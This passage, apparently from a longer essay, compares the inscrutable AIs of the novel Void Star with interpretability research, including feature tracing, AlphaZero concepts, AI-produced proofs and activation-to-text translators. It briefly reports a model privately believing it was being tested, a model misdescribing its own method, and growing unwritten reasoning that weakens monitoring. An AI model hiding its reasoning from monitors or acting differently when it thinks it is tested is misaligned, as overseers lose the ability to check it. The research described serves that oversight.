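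In a more promising example, Mason suggested that a "demigod-like super-AI" with all the world's financial data might have as vague an idea of how to manage the economy as past chairs of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Some systems are indeed hard to predict. Suppose that small errors in a forecast double every day, as they can in systems such as the weather. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately would then extend the forecast by only about ten days. An economy is also hard to predict because people change their behavior when they hear the forecast. Extra thought might help a superintelligence very little in cases like these.

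An AI would not need perfect foresight to be dangerous, though. A trader can make a fortune by predicting prices slightly better than everyone else. The central bankers in Mason's example had enormous influence over the economy despite what they failed to foresee.

### Airplanes, Elon Musk and human villains

Mason's last comparison was with an old prediction that the airplane would end war. It did not, he wrote, because battle spaces "remain complicated" and some effective fighting forces have no air force. He likewise expected AI to be significant without entirely shaping the future.

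This is a fair warning against claims that one invention will decide everything, but it is a weak argument about danger. Airplanes made war more destructive for people far from the front, and by 1945 bombing had burned whole cities. Someone who worried about bombing in 1910 would not have been wrong merely because other people were predicting peace. AI systems also already help to build their successors, which airplanes do not.

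When Berkeleyside asked about Elon Musk's reported fear that AIs might take over the world, Mason called it "utter nonsense" and said that Musk had probably seen too many science fiction movies. Seeing too many movies might explain Musk's fear, but it would not show that he was wrong. Mason's certainty also fits poorly with the comparison to physics in 1500, because if nobody really knows anything about AI, nobody can be so sure that it can't take over.

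Mason was less relaxed about the people who would control AI. Locke's profile on GotchaMobi presents the novel as a cautionary tale about the very rich, whose moral calculations might change once they could use inhuman abilities for their own ends. Mason said he only wanted to engage with the world that "seemed to be implicit in the present", not to criticize the technology investor Peter Thiel's "vision of a bold new tomorrow".

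People do misuse AI, and not only the rich. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people tried to use Claude for harms including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. These cases support Mason's concern about human villains, but they also count against his dismissal of AI's dangers, because a more capable model is more useful to a criminal even if it has no desires of its own.

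## Have machine minds proved unreadable? Evidence from 2017 to 2026

Almost nobody in *Void Star* can follow what an AI is thinking. Researchers have since learned enough about what happens inside real AI systems to check how well the novel's picture fits them. Mason did not propose this test, and he appears never to have commented on interpretability research. The little he has said about language models concerns whether they have minds at all. He thinks they are only statistical models of the Internet, so he could reply that reading one tells us nothing about a real artificial mind.

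In a 2017 review in Strange Horizons, Hilliard wrote that there was "a lot of technical merit" in the idea that even very advanced AI might be alien and inscrutable. He reasoned that neural networks take shape around specific tasks and lack people's built-in capacity for language and general reasoning. That described the networks of the time fairly well. But a language model takes shape around the task of predicting human language, and this affects what researchers find inside it.

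### How a language model adds 36 and 59

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of artificial neurons. Its developers can print out every number, but it is hard to say what the numbers mean because a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so there aren't enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

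Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to get around this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons with 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many respond to something a person can name. The researchers labeled features by reading the passages that activated them, then traced how the features influenced one another to produce an answer.

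Because a label could be wrong, the researchers tested their readings on the original model. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin", and the trace included a group of features for Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that they had read this step correctly.

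The model's method of addition is stranger. To add 36 and 59, it does two calculations at once. One estimates from "something near 36" and "something near 60" that "the sum is near 92". The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that "the sum ends in 5". The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method schools teach, but when the researchers traced the model's answer in that same conversation, they found the two parallel calculations again. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do addition by a different process.

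Parts of the method are familiar. Most people know by heart that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, and many estimate a sum before working it out. Combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, without ever carrying, is odd, but it takes only a few sentences to explain and needs no new concepts. The model readily gave its own explanation, which was wrong, whereas Irina, in the novel, sees an AI's thoughts and can't put them into words.

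The feature for 6 plus 9 also becomes active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume 36 came out in 1995. To predict the year, the model in effect adds the volume number to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This shortcut is easy to follow once seen but would be hard to guess in advance, and a large model may contain a vast number of them.

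Lindsey and colleagues compared English paragraphs with their French and Chinese translations and found that many of the same features were active in the middle layers, whichever language the model was reading. A smaller model showed less overlap. In a companion article, Anthropic called this "a degree of conceptual universality". English still has a special position as the language the model tends to answer in.

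These examples come from the roughly one quarter of prompts that gave the researchers satisfying insight. Even for those prompts, the researchers explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their second network also copied the first imperfectly, and they could not interpret the part it missed.

### Are the neurons readable already?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had been too pessimistic. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that researchers can study most neurons directly, without training a second network to untangle them. One famous neuron in an early image-recognition model responded to both cats and cars, and researchers had taken it as proof that networks pack unrelated things together. Cammarata, who had helped to establish that view, now thinks the neuron was responding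 to a V shape that both share.

He also retrained the image model with ordinary improvements to its design. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. Cammarata estimates from preliminary checks that about 90% of neuron responses in Qwen3-32B, a language model developed in China, have one main job and 7% have two related jobs, leaving 2% to 4% unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job.

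*Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, quotes two other researchers who were not convinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

Cammarata and Hilton may be measuring different things, since knowing what a neuron responds to is far from knowing how millions of neurons produce an answer together. If Cammarata is right about the neurons, the remaining problem is mostly one of size, and more researchers, or AI systems that run the experiments for them, could make progress on it.

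### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Language models are an easy case in one respect, because they learned from people. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it is closer to the AIs that Mason imagined.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people did not already have. They looked in its activations for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if another network could learn it from examples and AlphaZero's games reflected it better than human games did. They then picked positions that illustrated each concept.

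In the human study, four top grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in some of these positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four improved. Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people lack, but that this knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

Four players are too few to show how large the benefit is, and some of the improvement could have come from practice with that kind of position. More important for Mason's question, the researchers discarded any concept that another network could not learn. The study therefore shows that some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar knowledge can be taught, but not how much. People may be unable to learn the rest, or the method may have failed to isolate it.

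The researchers did something like Irina's job as a "computational translator", but they translated hardly anything into words. The grandmasters learned from examples, and a player could learn to choose better moves without being able to state the concept behind them. Irina thinks that "language won't suffice" for the glyphs, and it may not suffice for AlphaZero's concepts either, though people still learned some of them.

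The grandmasters had a large advantage over the scientists in *Solaris*, because they and AlphaZero play the same game and both play to win. The rules of chess gave them a shared frame of reference without any human training data. Real systems that work on problems set by people will usually have at least that much in common with people.

### Proofs that people can trust but not follow

Mason's AIs also produced software that nobody understood. People's understanding of code written by real AI depends partly on how much of it they read, and in the most extreme cases they can't read much.

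In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a broader version of an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish.

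A person can know that the theorem is true without reading the whole proof, by reading the theorem's statement and definitions and leaving Lean to check the rest. Opacity does much less harm here than in most software, because the statement specifies exactly what the code has to establish. Nobody has written such a statement for a typical phone app or hospital database, so a program can pass all its tests and still do something its users never wanted. A long Lean proof also isn't necessarily strange, because proofs in Lean spell out many small steps that mathematicians normally skip.

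A proof that OpenAI released in October 2026 comes closer to the novel. It settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on the approximate solutions that standard methods find is NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast algorithm can do it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had been trying to prove the conjecture for many years. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), published some of the messages she sent him on the evening of the release. She said the proof invents a "completely new bizarre code" and called it "some alien craziness". A code here stores information with enough redundancy that a test can detect errors by looking at only a few places.

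Moshkovitz complained about the paper's writing as well as its strangeness. She called it "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". It cited irrelevant work and relied on earlier results without explaining how they could apply. Better writing would solve these problems, and Moshkovitz had already found a way around them. She asked OpenAI's Astra model what the error test was supposed to guarantee, and it pieced together an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper.

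Moshkovitz's remarks about the strange part also show how much she had understood in one evening. She could tell that the construction was recursive, that it was a code with a test, and that it differed from two codes specialists already used for such problems. Irina can't say nearly as much about a glyph. Moshkovitz also suspected that a more natural proof might exist, using a code she already knew. If so, this proof is strange because of the route the AI took, not because the result is foreign to people. She expected mathematicians to have "a lot" to learn "from the aliens".

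The number of AI-generated proofs may be a bigger obstacle to understanding them than their strangeness. The Unique Games proof was one of 372 results that OpenAI released on the same day, and Aaronson wrote on October 7 that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs so far. If AI systems can produce hundreds of proofs at a time, specialists who each need weeks to digest one will fall behind. Mathematics would then be a little like the world Mason described in 2010, even if humans could understand each proof individually.

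### From activations to sentences

The leading interpretability teams have become less ambitious about explaining whole models. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models toward solving practical safety problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now favored work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely had proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable.

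*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced one such translator, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first turns a list of activations into a written description. The second receives only the description and tries to recover the original activations. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery, which pushes the first model to include more of the relevant information in its description.

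Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but had not said so. However, the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so they could work like a private code that conveys information perfectly without making sense to an outsider. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other techniques. Anthropic bases monitors of its models on tools of this kind, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

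Some of a model's activity may also be easier to put into words than the rest. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of patterns inside Claude, each associated with a particular word. Claude can use them to think about something without writing it down, and it can usually report them when asked. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that these patterns sit on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing, which is harder for the model to report. The two-track addition may well be part of that automatic processing. People can similarly recognize a face without being able to say how, so a model's inability to explain its own workings does not make it alien.

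Mason wrote that people and Lem's ocean had "no shared frame of reference". On present evidence, people and language models share a great deal. Researchers have found features for Texas, for rhymes and for the symptoms of a dangerous complication of pregnancy. They could recognize these features because the models learned from text that people wrote about such things. Mason imagined AIs that had developed without this shared background. Unlike the scientists in *Solaris*, interpretability researchers have many concepts that fit what they study, but the models have far too many parts for them to explain.

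That common ground could shrink. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch trouble by reading what they write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Existing methods are also much better at finding human concepts than anything else, because people have to label the features and read the descriptions. A truly foreign thought might show up only as a feature nobody could label, a gap in the copy, or a plausible but wrong sentence, and ordinary tool failures look the same.
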